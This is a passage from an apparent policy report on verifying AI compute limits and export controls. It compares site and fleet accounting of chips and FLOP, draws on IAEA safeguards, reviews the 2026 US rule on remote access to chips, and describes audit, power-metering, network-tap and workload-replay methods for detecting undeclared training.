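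A registry that tracks every chip doesn't need a reporting threshold. Rahman considers a registry especially effective against training at many small sites, because these sites are inefficient and the evader must acquire more chips. He expects little from monitoring internet traffic, since it is mostly encrypted and an evader can disguise its volume. Baker and colleagues want verifiers to look for large, decentralized collections of chips as well as hidden data centers. But a registry would not expose the four-provider run, because it lists the chips' owners rather than the customers who rent them.

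Each remedy also has costs for honest operators:

| Remedy | False matches | Privacy | Parties covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Few, because it adds nothing together | Providers hold owners' personal details | Providers and their largest customers |
| Adding up by owner | Independent companies with the same investor | Investors must disclose their holdings | Large customers, parents and affiliates |
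| Sharing between providers | Customers with similar names or a common reseller | Rivals may learn about each other's customers | Every provider that could host part of a run |
| Lower thresholds | More ordinary projects that look like parts of a run | Smaller companies must disclose their work | Potentially thousands, including universities |
| Tracking every chip | Few if serial numbers are reliable | Small owners must disclose where their chips are | Every owner and reseller |

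### When unrelated users look like one

Adding too much compute together causes the opposite error. Suppose 200 research groups at a university each use 5 × 10^22 FLOP through a shared cloud account. The account's total is 10^25, although no group has trained a model anywhere near that size. A reseller with hundreds of small customers can look the same to a provider. A single company's total can also overstate the size of its largest training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the final training run.

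Matching records creates more false alarms as the lists grow. Two providers with 10,000 customers each have 100 million possible pairs. If their software wrongly matches one pair in a million, they will have about 100 false matches to investigate. If each provider includes only its 100 largest customers, there are 10,000 pairs and about a 1% chance of a false match. If lowering the threshold makes each list ten times longer, there are a hundred times as many pairs.

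Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear whether the remote-access rule requires a data center to add together the compute it provides to separate restricted customers. Ten unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 80 H100s would exceed the limit together but not separately. If BIS adds them up, suppliers will need a license even when their customers are unrelated, but if it counts each customer separately, one company could avoid the limit by posing as ten.

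A regulator could reduce both errors by treating a high total as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of a violation. It could then look for signs of a common project, such as a shared payer, the same engineers on several accounts, or regular data transfers between the sites. The university could respond by showing that its groups have separate budgets and models.

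## Are accounts more revealing for each site or for a whole fleet?

A developer can split a training run across sites to stay below a threshold, and a diverter can take a little from each site. A verifier who examines each site separately may then see nothing unusual. But a verifier who examines only the fleet's total may miss a large loss at one site, because small errors at the others can hide it. The verifier therefore has to decide whether to close a balance (the amount in the records minus the amount found) for each site or for the whole fleet.

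Whether site or fleet accounts reveal more depends on how the diverter spreads the loss and whether the verifier measures an amount or counts objects. The fleets used here to compare the two designs are imaginary, so the results only illustrate the arithmetic. Avellar and Grunewald rate each of their ten verification methods separately, so their ratings don't show how site and fleet accounts would compare in practice.

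### Measuring compute use

Suppose a company has 16 sites with 10,000 H100s each. At 40% utilization, each site does about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in sixty days. A verifier measures each site's computation and subtracts the work the company declared. Each measurement has a typical error (the standard error, σ) of 10^24 FLOP, which is 5% of the site's work. Assume for now that the errors are independent, so a high reading at one site does not make a high reading at another more likely.

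The company secretly does 12σ of extra work, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model above the European threshold. If it does all of it at one site, that site's balance will be off by 12 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

The same work is less obvious in the fleet's total. Independent errors partly cancel when the verifier adds them, so the standard error of the total grows with the square root of the number of sites. For 16 sites it is √16 × σ, or 4σ, so the secret work is only three standard errors in the total.

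If the company instead spreads the work evenly, each site's balance will be off by 0.75 standard errors, which is well within the normal range, but the fleet's total will still be off by three.

To calculate the chances of detection from these figures, the verifier must decide how many false alarms to accept. Suppose it wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in each sixty-day period. If it tests only the fleet's total, it can investigate whenever that total is off by more than 1.645 standard errors. If it instead tested 16 sites separately with the same limit, it would have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm, so it must raise the limit at each site to about 2.73 standard errors.

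| Sites with secret work | Standard errors at each | Chance that a site test detects it | Chance that the fleet test detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Almost 100% | 91% |
| 4 | 3 | 98% | 91% |
| 8 | 1.5 | 62% | 91% |
| 16 | 0.75 | 32% | 91% |

Site tests work better than the fleet test if the company uses four sites or fewer, and worse if it uses more. A company that expected only site tests would use all 16 sites, although it would lose some efficiency and more of its staff might learn of the project.

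Small remainders can also add up when there is no measurement error. Scher and Thiergart describe a data center operator that records what its chips do, lets a verifier check the record, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain unverified for a violation. Suppose ten sites have 10,000 H100s each, and 5% of the chip-hours at each site remain unverified. One site's remainder is equivalent to 500 chips, which would need about 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. All ten are equivalent to 5,000 chips, which would need about two months. Each site's argument could be sound even if the fleet has enough unverified time for a large training run.

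### Errors that every site shares

The fleet test loses most of its advantage if the errors at different sites are not independent. Suppose the verifier estimates each site's work from the number of chips, the time they ran and an assumed utilization of 40%. If the true figure is 42%, the estimate will be too low by about 5%, or one σ, at every site. Because these errors cannot cancel, the error of the total grows with the number of sites rather than with its square root. For 16 sites, it is 16σ instead of 4σ.

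The secret work of 12σ is then only 0.75 standard errors in the fleet's total, and the chance of detecting it falls from 91% to about 19%. A mistake of two percentage points in one assumption is enough to cause this drop. Baker and colleagues report that the utilization of AI chips can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, and that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements.

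Even a small shared error matters in a large fleet. If k sites each have an independent error σ and a shared error s, the standard error of the total is:

√(kσ² + k²s²)

If 16 sites each have an independent error of σ and share an error a quarter as large, the standard error of their total is about 5.7σ. The secret work then equals 2.1 standard errors instead of three. With 100 sites, a shared error of a tenth of σ would add as much to the total's error as the independent errors combined.

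If the secret work is all at one site, the verifier can detect it despite a shared error by comparing the sites. The wrong assumption shifts all 16 balances by the same amount, so a site with 12σ of extra work still stands out from the other 15. The comparison doesn't help if the company spreads the work evenly, because 0.75σ of extra work at every site looks the same as a slightly wrong assumption.

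The IAEA has the same problem with scales and laboratory instruments. It distinguishes random errors, which shrink when inspectors average repeated measurements, from systematic errors, which do not. Inspectors estimate systematic errors by measuring a standard, an object whose true value they know. A compute verifier could similarly run a job of known size at each site and time it. The verifier could also estimate utilization separately for each site to make its errors more nearly independent.

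One option that Baker and colleagues consider is counting the hours in which chips are active, which avoids estimating the chips' total FLOP. But the verifier must then assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently. If this assumption is wrong in the same way at every site, it introduces another error that the sites share.

### Counting chips

A count of chips with reliable serial numbers doesn't have this kind of measurement error. If inspectors check every chip at every site, the site balances show all the losses, and adding them together gives only the total loss. The choice between site and fleet accounts matters more when inspectors check only a sample.

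Suppose a fleet has ten sites with 10,000 chips each, and ten chips at each site are missing or fake. Inspectors check 295 chips per site, the sample that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 bad chips at a single site. With only ten bad chips, the chance at each site is:

1 − (1 − 0.0295)^10 ≈ 26%

The chance that at least one of the ten site checks finds something is much higher:

1 − (1 − 0.0295)^100 ≈ 95%

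The exponent in the second formula is the number of bad chips in the whole fleet. So if inspectors sample the same fraction at every site, the chance of detection is about 95% whether the diverter takes ten chips from each site or 100 from one. Spreading the loss doesn't help the diverter, as long as someone looks at all ten results together.

Treating the fleet as one population also saves work. The ten samples total 2,950 chips, which would take about 250 hours to check at five minutes each. For a 95% chance of finding the loss at each site separately, inspectors would have to check 2,590 chips per site, or 25,900 in total, which would take more than 2,100 hours.

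However, a pooled sample provides little evidence. On average, the inspectors will find about three bad chips in the entire fleet and none at about seven of the ten sites. An inspector who finds a single missing chip among 295 may reasonably suspect a clerical mistake. The finding looks more serious to someone who knows that two other sites each had one too, so the inspectors should record every unexplained chip on a shared list.

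To save on travel, inspectors might check 1,475 chips at each of two randomly chosen sites instead of 295 at each of ten. This works well if the bad chips are spread evenly across the sites, because inspectors then have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If all 100 bad chips are at one site, inspectors have only a 20% chance of visiting it. They should either visit every site eventually or use remote checks at the sites they skip.

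### Borrowing

Adding site counts can also produce a false total. Suppose a company lists 10,000 chips at each of two sites but has sold 500 from the first. Staff bring 500 chips over from the second site before an inspector counts the first on Monday, then return them before the inspector counts the second on Thursday. Both counts come to 10,000, so the fleet's total appears to be 20,000, although the company has only 19,500 chips.

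The IAEA calls this borrowing. For most facilities without plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the agency normally gives a week's notice of a routine inspection. The same notice would be long enough to move chips between many pairs of data centers.

Serial numbers are the cheapest defense, with attestation as a backup in case staff have changed the labels.

The company might instead list the same 500 serial numbers in both sites' ledgers from the start. Each chip will then match the local ledger whenever an inspector visits, so neither site's account will show a problem. Anyone with both complete ledgers can find the duplicates with a simple computer search. But if the verifier sees only a random sample of 295 entries from each ledger, the chance that any of the 500 will appear in both samples is just 35%.

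Inspectors can also count at several sites at the same time, so that no chip is counted twice. The IAEA does this by inspecting two or more facilities simultaneously or within a short period. For chips, that period would have to be shorter than the time it takes to remove servers, drive them to another site and reinstall them. Inspectors would also have to cover every site close enough to lend chips. For a fleet with ten neighboring sites, checking 295 chips at each in one eight-hour day would take about 31 inspectors, while ten inspectors would need three or four days.

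Combining attestation with delay checks makes it much easier to count running chips simultaneously, because a verifier can challenge the whole fleet within a few minutes and send inspectors only to the chips that do not respond.

If a simultaneous count is impractical, the company can freeze transfers between its sites from the first count to the last. At the failure rate used in earlier examples, a fleet of 100,000 chips has about nine failures a week, so a small stock of spares at each site would cover a short freeze. Guards or cameras at the loading docks would have to confirm that nothing moved.

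At plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA may replace simultaneous inspections with random, short-notice ones. The operator sends its records to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, before it knows when inspectors will come, so it can't adjust earlier entries to fit the inspection and has little time to borrow material. The agency designed this system to cover all domestic transfers as well as borrowing. Data centers could use a similar system, with operators sending a daily hash of the ledger to the mailbox.

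### Surpluses and chips in transit

A fleet's balance can be zero even when its records are badly wrong. If one site has 40 chips too few and another has 40 too many, the total will be correct. The cause may be innocent, such as an unrecorded transfer, or the company may have sold 40 listed chips and covered the loss with 40 that it had never declared. The totals are the same in both cases, but the surplus chips will have the serial numbers of the missing ones only if they were transferred.

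The same problem affects measurements of compute use. A company could secretly do 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of work at one site and falsely declare the same amount at another. The fleet's declared and measured totals would agree, but measured use would exceed declared use at the first site and fall short of it at the second. The verifier should therefore test each site for differences in both directions and not let a surplus at one site offset a shortfall at another.

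Chips in transit cause a different error. If 500 chips leave one site on June 28 and reach another on July 3, neither site will have them on June 30, and adding the site counts will give a fleet total that is 500 too low. If the receiving site records the chips when they leave the sender, its own balance will show a loss instead.

The fleet ledger therefore needs an account for chips in transit, with their serial numbers, carrier and expected arrival date. A fleet that moves 1,000 chips a week, with an average trip of five days, will have about 700 in transit at any moment, which is close to the 800 that could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in a year.

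A company could hide chips it has sold by listing them as permanently in transit. A deadline would limit this, because any chip that had not arrived on time would be listed as missing. Signal-delay checks don't work in transit, but seals might help. The IAEA notes that some states let operators put the agency's electronic seals on items before shipment. A seal on a crate of servers could show whether anyone opened the crate on the way.

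Small losses on many trips may also be hard to notice. For nuclear material, the agency keeps a running sum of shipper/receiver differences. If five chips disappear from each of 40 shipments, each loss may look like a packing mistake, but the running sum will be 200 chips.

### Owners, operators and tenants

Several companies may have a claim to the same chips. A finance company might own 4,000 chips in a landlord's building and lease them to a cloud provider, which runs them and rents them to a developer. If the finance company, the provider and the developer each report the chips, a regulator who adds up the reports will count 12,000. The regulator will miss the chips entirely if each company assumes that another will report them.

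A rule's wording can allow either mistake. Executive Order 14110 applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, which might have described more than one of these companies.

Site accounts have an advantage here because the number of chips in a building does not depend on who owns them. But each account has to cover the whole building. If two providers share it and each reports only its own halls, both reports may omit chips in a shared storeroom.

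For fleet accounts, one company should be responsible for reporting each chip's presence. The provider that runs the chip makes the most sense, because its staff can find and test it. The owner would report sales and leases, and the developer would report how many chips it used and for how long. A registry could match the owner's and provider's reports by serial number and count each chip once. If a chip appeared in the owner's report but not the provider's, the regulator would know which chip to ask about.

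A developer usually cannot see the serial numbers of rented chips, so the regulator must compare the developer's report with the provider's records of how many chips it supplied. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to customers, and they rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive.

Two countries' fleets can also overlap. Chips that an American company owns in Malaysia could appear in an American total based on ownership and a Malaysian total based on location. Both totals may be correct, but adding them would count the chips twice. An agreement that limits each country's computing power would need to use one basis for every country.

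### Site and state accounts at the IAEA

The IAEA uses different scales for different accounts. It generally wants the size of a balance area to reflect how accurately an operator can establish the balance. It may combine areas at different sites into one if it decides that this meets its verification needs. A "catch-all" area can cover many small holdings in a country, often with each location as a separate measurement point. Similarly, a university with 20 small clusters of AI chips might file one ledger that lists each cluster.

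The agency can also plan inspections for one facility, for a group of facilities on one site, or for all the material of a certain type in a country. An inspection goal for a single facility concerns the loss of one significant quantity there. If the significant quantity is 800 chips, ten data centers could each lose 100, for a fleet total of 1,000, without any one of them reaching it. A plan for the whole country could add these losses together.

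The agency began paying more attention to whole states in the 1990s, after its inspectors had concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although all the weapons programs involved either became known or ended before they produced a weapon. The strongest version of the newer system had no known major failures when he wrote.

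This history supports fleet accounts less than it may seem to. Adding Iraq's declared balances together would not have revealed a facility that was missing from all of them. The newer system improved on the old one because it also used information about each state's technical abilities and the ways it could obtain material for a weapon, among other things.

### Speed, secrecy, cost and central records

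Site accounts usually locate a loss faster. If a fleet account shows only that 100 of 100,000 chips are missing, inspectors may have to search every building, while with site accounts they know where to start. A fleet ledger with serial numbers removes much of this disadvantage, because it lists each missing chip's last recorded site. But if secret work is spread over 16 sites, there may be no single site to investigate, and the verifier will have to question the company as a whole.

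A fleet balance also can't be completed until the last site has been counted. If one team spends a week at each of ten sites, the total will take ten weeks, more than twice as long as 10,000 stolen chips would need to reach 10^25 FLOP. Frequent site checks are therefore better for detecting abrupt diversion, while fleet accounts are better for detecting many small losses.

Secrecy is a stronger argument for fleet totals, because site accounts disclose each data center's location and size. Still, Baker argues that states have accepted similar disclosures before. Nearly all agreed to give the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases.

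A sensitive hall inside a data center can have its own account. At a state's request, the IAEA may draw a special balance area around a plant's process step if that step involves commercial secrets. Inspectors could similarly count chips as they entered and left the hall, and use attestation to confirm that the rest were still inside. They would not need to see the servers or learn what the servers were used for.

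Fleet accounts can save inspection time, as the pooled sample shows, but someone must first make the sites' records compatible if, for example, some list chips and others list servers. The IAEA's experience suggests that the effort can be worthwhile, because the agency can do fewer checks at some of a state's facilities once it has concluded that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

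A fleet account depends on a central record. Avellar and Grunewald argue that their proposed registry would provide a "single source of truth" for finding inconsistent reports and patterns of diversion. But if everyone relies on the same record, an employee who deletes the entries for 500 chips can hide the chips' removal. Separate site ledgers with dated copies would still contain the deleted serial numbers, so sites should keep their own ledgers rather than download them from the registry.

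### A two-level ledger

A verifier can keep both kinds of account and require them to agree. The fleet ledger combines the site ledgers with an account for chips in transit. Each serial number may be assigned to only one site, or to the transit account, at a time. When chips move, the sending site records their departure and the receiving site records their arrival under the same serial numbers.

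Here is a quarter's result for a fleet that began with 30,000 chips and neither bought nor sold any:

| Account | Opening | In | Out | Expected | Found | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 10,000 | 0 | 500 | 9,500 | 9,460 | 40 |
| Site B | 8,000 | 480 | 0 | 8,480 | 8,480 | 0 |
| Site C | 12,000 | 0 | 100 | 11,900 | 11,940 | −40 |
| In transit | 0 | 600 | 480 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Fleet | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 30,000 | 29,980 | 20 |

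The fleet's balance suggests that 20 chips are missing, but the four accounts above it also show a shortage and a surplus that cancel out in the total. Site A shipped 500 chips to Site B, which received only 480, so 20 disappeared on the way. The carrier has confirmed that it still has 100 chips bound from Site C to Site A. Site A is also 40 chips short, while Site C has 40 too many.

The verifier compares serial numbers and finds that 25 of the extra chips at Site C came from Site A, with no record of the transfer. The other 15 are not in the fleet's records. The fleet is therefore missing 35 listed chips, 15 from Site A and 20 from the shipment, and has 15 undeclared chips. Site C's own ledger would have shown its surplus but not where the chips came from, and the fleet total alone would have understated the loss by 15.

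For measured compute use, the verifier can run both the site tests and the fleet test, and divide the permitted false alarms between them. In the example with 16 sites and independent errors, the fleet test and the site tests as a group could each have a 2.5% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. The verifier would still be almost certain to detect 12σ of secret work at one site. If the company spread the work evenly across the sites, the chance of detection would be at least 85%, compared with 91% for the fleet test alone and 32% for the site tests alone. Running both does not correct for errors shared across sites, so the verifier would still have to check its utilization estimates.

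Requiring two entries is also a weaker safeguard when the same company runs both sites. The company could sell 500 chips from Site A and record a transfer to Site B, where staff would record a false arrival. Site A's accounts would then balance, and the shortage would appear at Site B only when someone counted the chips there. Before that count, the company could record another false transfer and move the shortage to Site C.

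A freeze on transfers during the counts would stop this, because the shortage would have to appear at some site when the inspectors arrived. At other times, the verifier should compare the two entries with evidence the company doesn't control, such as the carrier's records or signed responses from the chips at their new site. If Site B reports the arrival of 500 chips and none of them responds within a few days, an inspector should go there before the company can record another transfer.

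## Can compute be diverted without moving a chip?

A company that cannot legally buy AI chips can still use them by renting computing power over a network, and an operator can run a job that it has not declared. Neither changes the number or location of the chips, so both can happen while every serial number matches the fleet's ledgers. To detect either, a verifier needs records of who uses the chips and evidence of what the chips compute.

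### Renting what a company may not buy

Since 2022, US export controls have made it difficult for Chinese companies to buy the most advanced AI chips, but they could still rent them abroad. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), China policy expert Paul Triolo says that companies in Southeast Asia could legally buy the chips and rent them to Chinese firms. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review.

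Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, serves Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. Nvidia said it had counted Megaspeed's chips, but even a correct count that found every chip in place could not show who was using them.

### The remote-access rule

BIS's rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the agency now treats remote access as a form of diversion that can raise the same concerns as shipping chips to China.

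A supplier needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows the chips are going to a data center, or several linked ones, that will give restricted companies more than 12 million units of processing performance (about 758 H100s). Restricted companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, a US list of countries under arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS will decide on applications case by case.

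The rule also covers chips that have already been delivered. If a data center later starts providing that much computing power to a restricted company, its owner or operator needs a license, even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn the recipient about the rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

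Data centers that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this grace period.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online store, are exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the condition that a system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose. The data center must also file a report online. To check the claim, a regulator would need evidence of what the chips are running, because the same chips can run a recommender system or a language model.

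A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, but Katten notes that the exemption requires monthly reports. Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates also faces a new license requirement, with an exception for approved companies. If a country tolerates evasion, BIS may impose import restrictions or tighter controls on chips.

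The threshold of 12 million units is not the only test. Since 2023, a license has been necessary for chips that are "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or another restricted country. BIS now says that this always included chips whose exclusive or primary remote user was such a company, and it defines "primary" as more than 50% of the data center's total compute. The two tests can give different answers:

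| H100s at the data center | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Above 12 million units? | More than 50% of compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 600 | No | No |

An auditor therefore has to know both how much computing power each customer gets and how much the data center has in total.

According to Holland & Knight, the rule also removed the Data Center Validated End User authorization. This ended the half-yearly reports from approved data centers, which were a source of such information. BIS could still attach similar conditions to individual licenses.

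### Objections to the rule

BIS may lack the authority to regulate rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance in which the agency advised that providing computational capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed new powers from Congress. Representative Michael Lawler argued that existing "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access. His bill to extend the controls to it passed the House but has not become law. This objection is weaker for new shipments than for chips already abroad, because BIS clearly has the authority to require licenses for exporting chips.

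Lawyers also object to how BIS now reads its 2023 rule. National Law Review points out that the rule did not expressly mention computing services, and that companies appeared free to rent out chips under the law as BIS enforced it. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable". BIS nevertheless advises companies that broke the rule under its current reading to report themselves. This could discourage data centers from handing over old usage records, which an auditor would need to establish a baseline.

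The rule does not define "remote access", and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are and how they use the capacity. Existing contracts may not give operators a right to that information. Companies can send BIS comments until January 19, 2027, but they must comply in the meantime.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, and its foreign ministry accused Washington of economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the rule would raise costs and slow innovation at Chinese AI companies but leave Chinese chip makers with the whole domestic market. Any account of compute that relies on Nvidia's sales records would miss the chips those companies make and sell in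 China.

### Auditing a provider's records

The customer checks that suppliers must ask about do not show how much computing power each customer used. To find that out, an auditor could work through a month of the provider's records:

1. Collect the allocation logs. A cloud provider's scheduling software records which chips each account had, and when. The auditor checks that the serial numbers match the site's ledger and that no chip was assigned to two accounts at once.
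2. Compare the logs with the billed chip-hours. One chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. Free trials and unused reservations can explain some differences, but a difference could also mean that someone gave a customer chips without sending an invoice.
3. Convert chip-hours into FLOP with the usual formula, using a utilization figure for each customer's work.
4. Add up the accounts that belong to the same owner, and record the largest number of chips the owner had at one time. Customers who spread their work over several providers will look smaller than they are unless those providers also share their records.
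5. Add up all the customers, the provider's own jobs, repairs and idle time, and compare the result with the capacity of the site.

The largest number of chips a customer rents at once matters because the American threshold is a rate, while a limit on training is a total. A customer that rents 700 H100s for 30 days uses 504,000 chip-hours, and so does one that rents 7,000 for three days. On a plain reading, only the 7,000-chip rental exceeds the threshold of 12 million units.

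Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s. Over 30 days, it has 7.2 million chip-hours to account for:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Customer A | −2,880,000 |
| Customer B | −1,440,000 |
| Customer C | −720,000 |
| Provider's own jobs | −900,000 |
| Repairs | −144,000 |
| Recorded idle time | −1,008,000 |
| Unexplained | 108,000 |

The unexplained time equals 150 chips running all month. At 40% utilization, they could do about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The auditor would ask which chips had the gaps and whether those gaps were scattered, as they might be after logging errors, or concentrated on the same servers night after night.

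An audit like this needs no new equipment, but it relies on records the provider keeps about itself. A provider that works with a customer to hide a job can record the time as idle. A customer can also mislead an honest provider, because the provider sees which account used the chips but not what that account computed. The customer may be the only party that knows its real utilization.

### The balance for compute use

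A verifier who wants to detect undeclared work can close a balance for compute, much as an inspector closes one for chips:

available compute − declared workloads − recorded idle time = unexplained compute

All the terms are in FLOP. Available compute is the number of operations the chips could have done at a realistic utilization. Recorded idle time is the part of available compute that the operator says it did not use.

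Suppose the 10,000 H100s ran without a break for 30 days. At their peak rate, they would have done 26 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilization, they would have done about 10.4 × 10^24. If the operator declares that much work, the balance is zero. But if the chips could have reached 45% utilization, the available compute was 11.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and 1.3 × 10^24 remains unexplained.

That is more than the 10^24 FLOP above which Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would ban training runs, so an uncertainty of five percentage points in utilization is enough to hide a banned run. To bring the uncertainty below that limit, the verifier must know utilization to within 3.9 points. Over a year, the same cluster can perform about twelve times as much computation, so the margin shrinks to about a third of a point. With 100,000 chips, five points in one month amount to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the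 European threshold.

False idle time creates a similar gap. An operator that recorded a tenth of the month as idle but used it for other work could do about 10^24 FLOP in that time.

The verifier can check the operator's figures for utilization and idle time against independent measurements of whether the chips were busy, what information went in and out, and how long the declared work should have taken.

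### Power accounting

Electricity meters are most useful for checking idle time. Suppose a busy chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts and an idle one draws 0.5. If all 10,000 chips are busy for 30 days, the site uses 10.8 gigawatt-hours. If a tenth of the chip-hours are idle, it uses about 10.1. That difference of about 7% is well above the error of a meter accurate to 1%, so an operator could not plausibly report those chip-hours as idle if the chips had been working.

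The same meter is much less useful for measuring utilization. A chip waiting for data can still draw a lot of power, and a faster program doesn't necessarily use proportionately more. The weather also changes how much electricity the cooling needs. Meters on the racks avoid that problem, but they cannot show whether the job on a busy chip is the one the operator declared. If undeclared work replaces declared work, electricity use may hardly change.

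The verifier has to trust the meters and know that no other source of power reaches the racks. It also needs to know how much power each chip model draws under different workloads, ideally from its own tests. Baker and colleagues rejected electricity as a basis for accounting because so many other things use it, but that objection matters less inside a building known to contain AI chips.

Large sites already have meters, so the added cost would mostly be for meters on individual racks and people to analyze the readings. Governments are starting to ask for the data. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A regulator with both figures could at least notice a site that used far more power than its declared workload needed.

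### Network taps

A network tap copies the signals that pass through a cable. In an optical fiber, the tap can be a passive splitter, a piece of glass that diverts part of the light into a second fiber without using software or power.

A tap between the chips captures the numbers they exchange while working on a job together, such as the changes that a training run combines after each step. A tap at the edge of the cluster captures the prompts and data entering it and the answers leaving it. Internal taps give more direct evidence of what the chips are computing, but there are many more cables to tap inside a cluster than at its edge.

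Taps could also help enforce a limit on traffic. Scher and Thiergart consider networking equipment that would give chips enough bandwidth for one type of work but not for another. This relies on large training runs needing more communication than running a finished model does. The low-communication training methods that let distant sites work together narrow this difference, so a limit that worked against older methods may not work against newer ones. Traffic limits at the edge of a site serve a separate purpose, which is to protect weights.

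One estimate puts the cost of taps inside a data center at about 0.2–1.5% of the data center's cost, or $1 million to $7.5 million for a $500 million data center. The verifier must also be sure that the taps cover every cable and that nobody has altered the equipment that processes the copies. The operator needs assurance that the copies will not reveal its model or its customers' data, so almost no operator would accept a tap that sent everything straight to a foreign government.

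### Recording everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that tries to meet both sides' needs. The "Secure Gateway Device" sits on the links between a cluster and the outside world and hashes all content passing in either direction. The verifier receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the original content.

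A message from a customer would go through these stages:

1. It arrives in encrypted form, and the operator's own equipment decrypts it.
2. The device cleans up the technical information around the message. Network messages contain numbers that can take almost any value, so someone could use them to carry a hidden signal. The device replaces them with random ones and evens out the timing.
3. It hashes the content and passes the message on to the chips. The answer goes through the same steps on its way out.
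4. The hash travels to the verifier through a fiber with a passive splitter, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is being sent. Both sides record the time.
5. The verifier may later choose some hashes and ask for the originals. The operator sends them to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the verifier.

Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. For example, each side contributes to the random numbers and commits to its part before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the result. Cankaya and colleagues consider this important because no single technique can yet assure two rivals that a chip contains no hidden flaw. A software update also could not fix a flaw in the hardware.

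The design is meant to make it infeasible to send the results of undeclared work out through the monitored cables without leaving a record. It therefore depends on physical surveillance of the building to ensure that there are no other cables or transmitters and that nobody carries out storage drives. It does not stop undeclared work from running, so an operator could secretly train a model and might still find a use for it inside the cluster.

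The monitored traffic has weaknesses too. Customers can write anything in a prompt, so the device cannot strip hidden signals from incoming text as it does from the technical fields. Answers are also a problem because a language model can respond to the same prompt in more than one way. The design also assumes that the cluster mainly serves a language model to outside customers, so it may need changes for a site that mainly trains models.

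The operator would have to store the originals for as long as the agreement required. A link of 100 gigabits per second, a typical speed at the edge of a data center, would carry about 32 petabytes in 30 days at full capacity. A large site has many such links, although few are full all the time. The device would also have to handle millions of messages per second on each link. For clusters of 100,000 chips or more, many devices would probably share the work.

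Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, plus relatively cheap parts. This excludes the surveillance and the secure facility, which could cost much more. The complete device is still a design, but some of its components have precedents. In 2003, researchers built software that rewrites network messages to remove hidden signals, and a version that runs on repurposed network switches followed in 2020.

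### Rerunning samples of declared work

Traffic records become more useful if the verifier can check that the declared work produced them. The operator supplies the model, inputs and software for a randomly chosen piece of work, and a separate cluster reruns it. If the outputs do not match the recorded ones, the declaration is false or incomplete.

The samples can be small. If the 10,000 H100s are in servers of eight and were busy all month, they ran for 900,000 server-hours. To disguise a secret run of 10^24 FLOP as declared work, an operator would have to misreport almost 10% of those hours. A random sample of 30 server-hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one misreported hour. For a run a tenth of the size, the verifier would need about 310 server-hours for the same chance. A single server could rerun those in 13 days, and they are less than 0.04% of the month's work.

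Rerunning work also helps resolve the doubt about utilization. If the operator says a job took an hour at 40% utilization, but identical chips can finish it in 53 minutes at 45%, the verifier has found the missing five percentage points. The original job may have waited for a slow network or restarted after a failure, so the difference doesn't prove secret work. But the operator would have to explain why such delays happened all month, and its logs should record them.

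The main technical difficulty is that chips may not produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a computation. They round their results, and changing the order of additions can change the rounding. The verifier must allow for small differences, but a generous allowance would leave room for hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues call precise replay an important challenge and leave it to other researchers.

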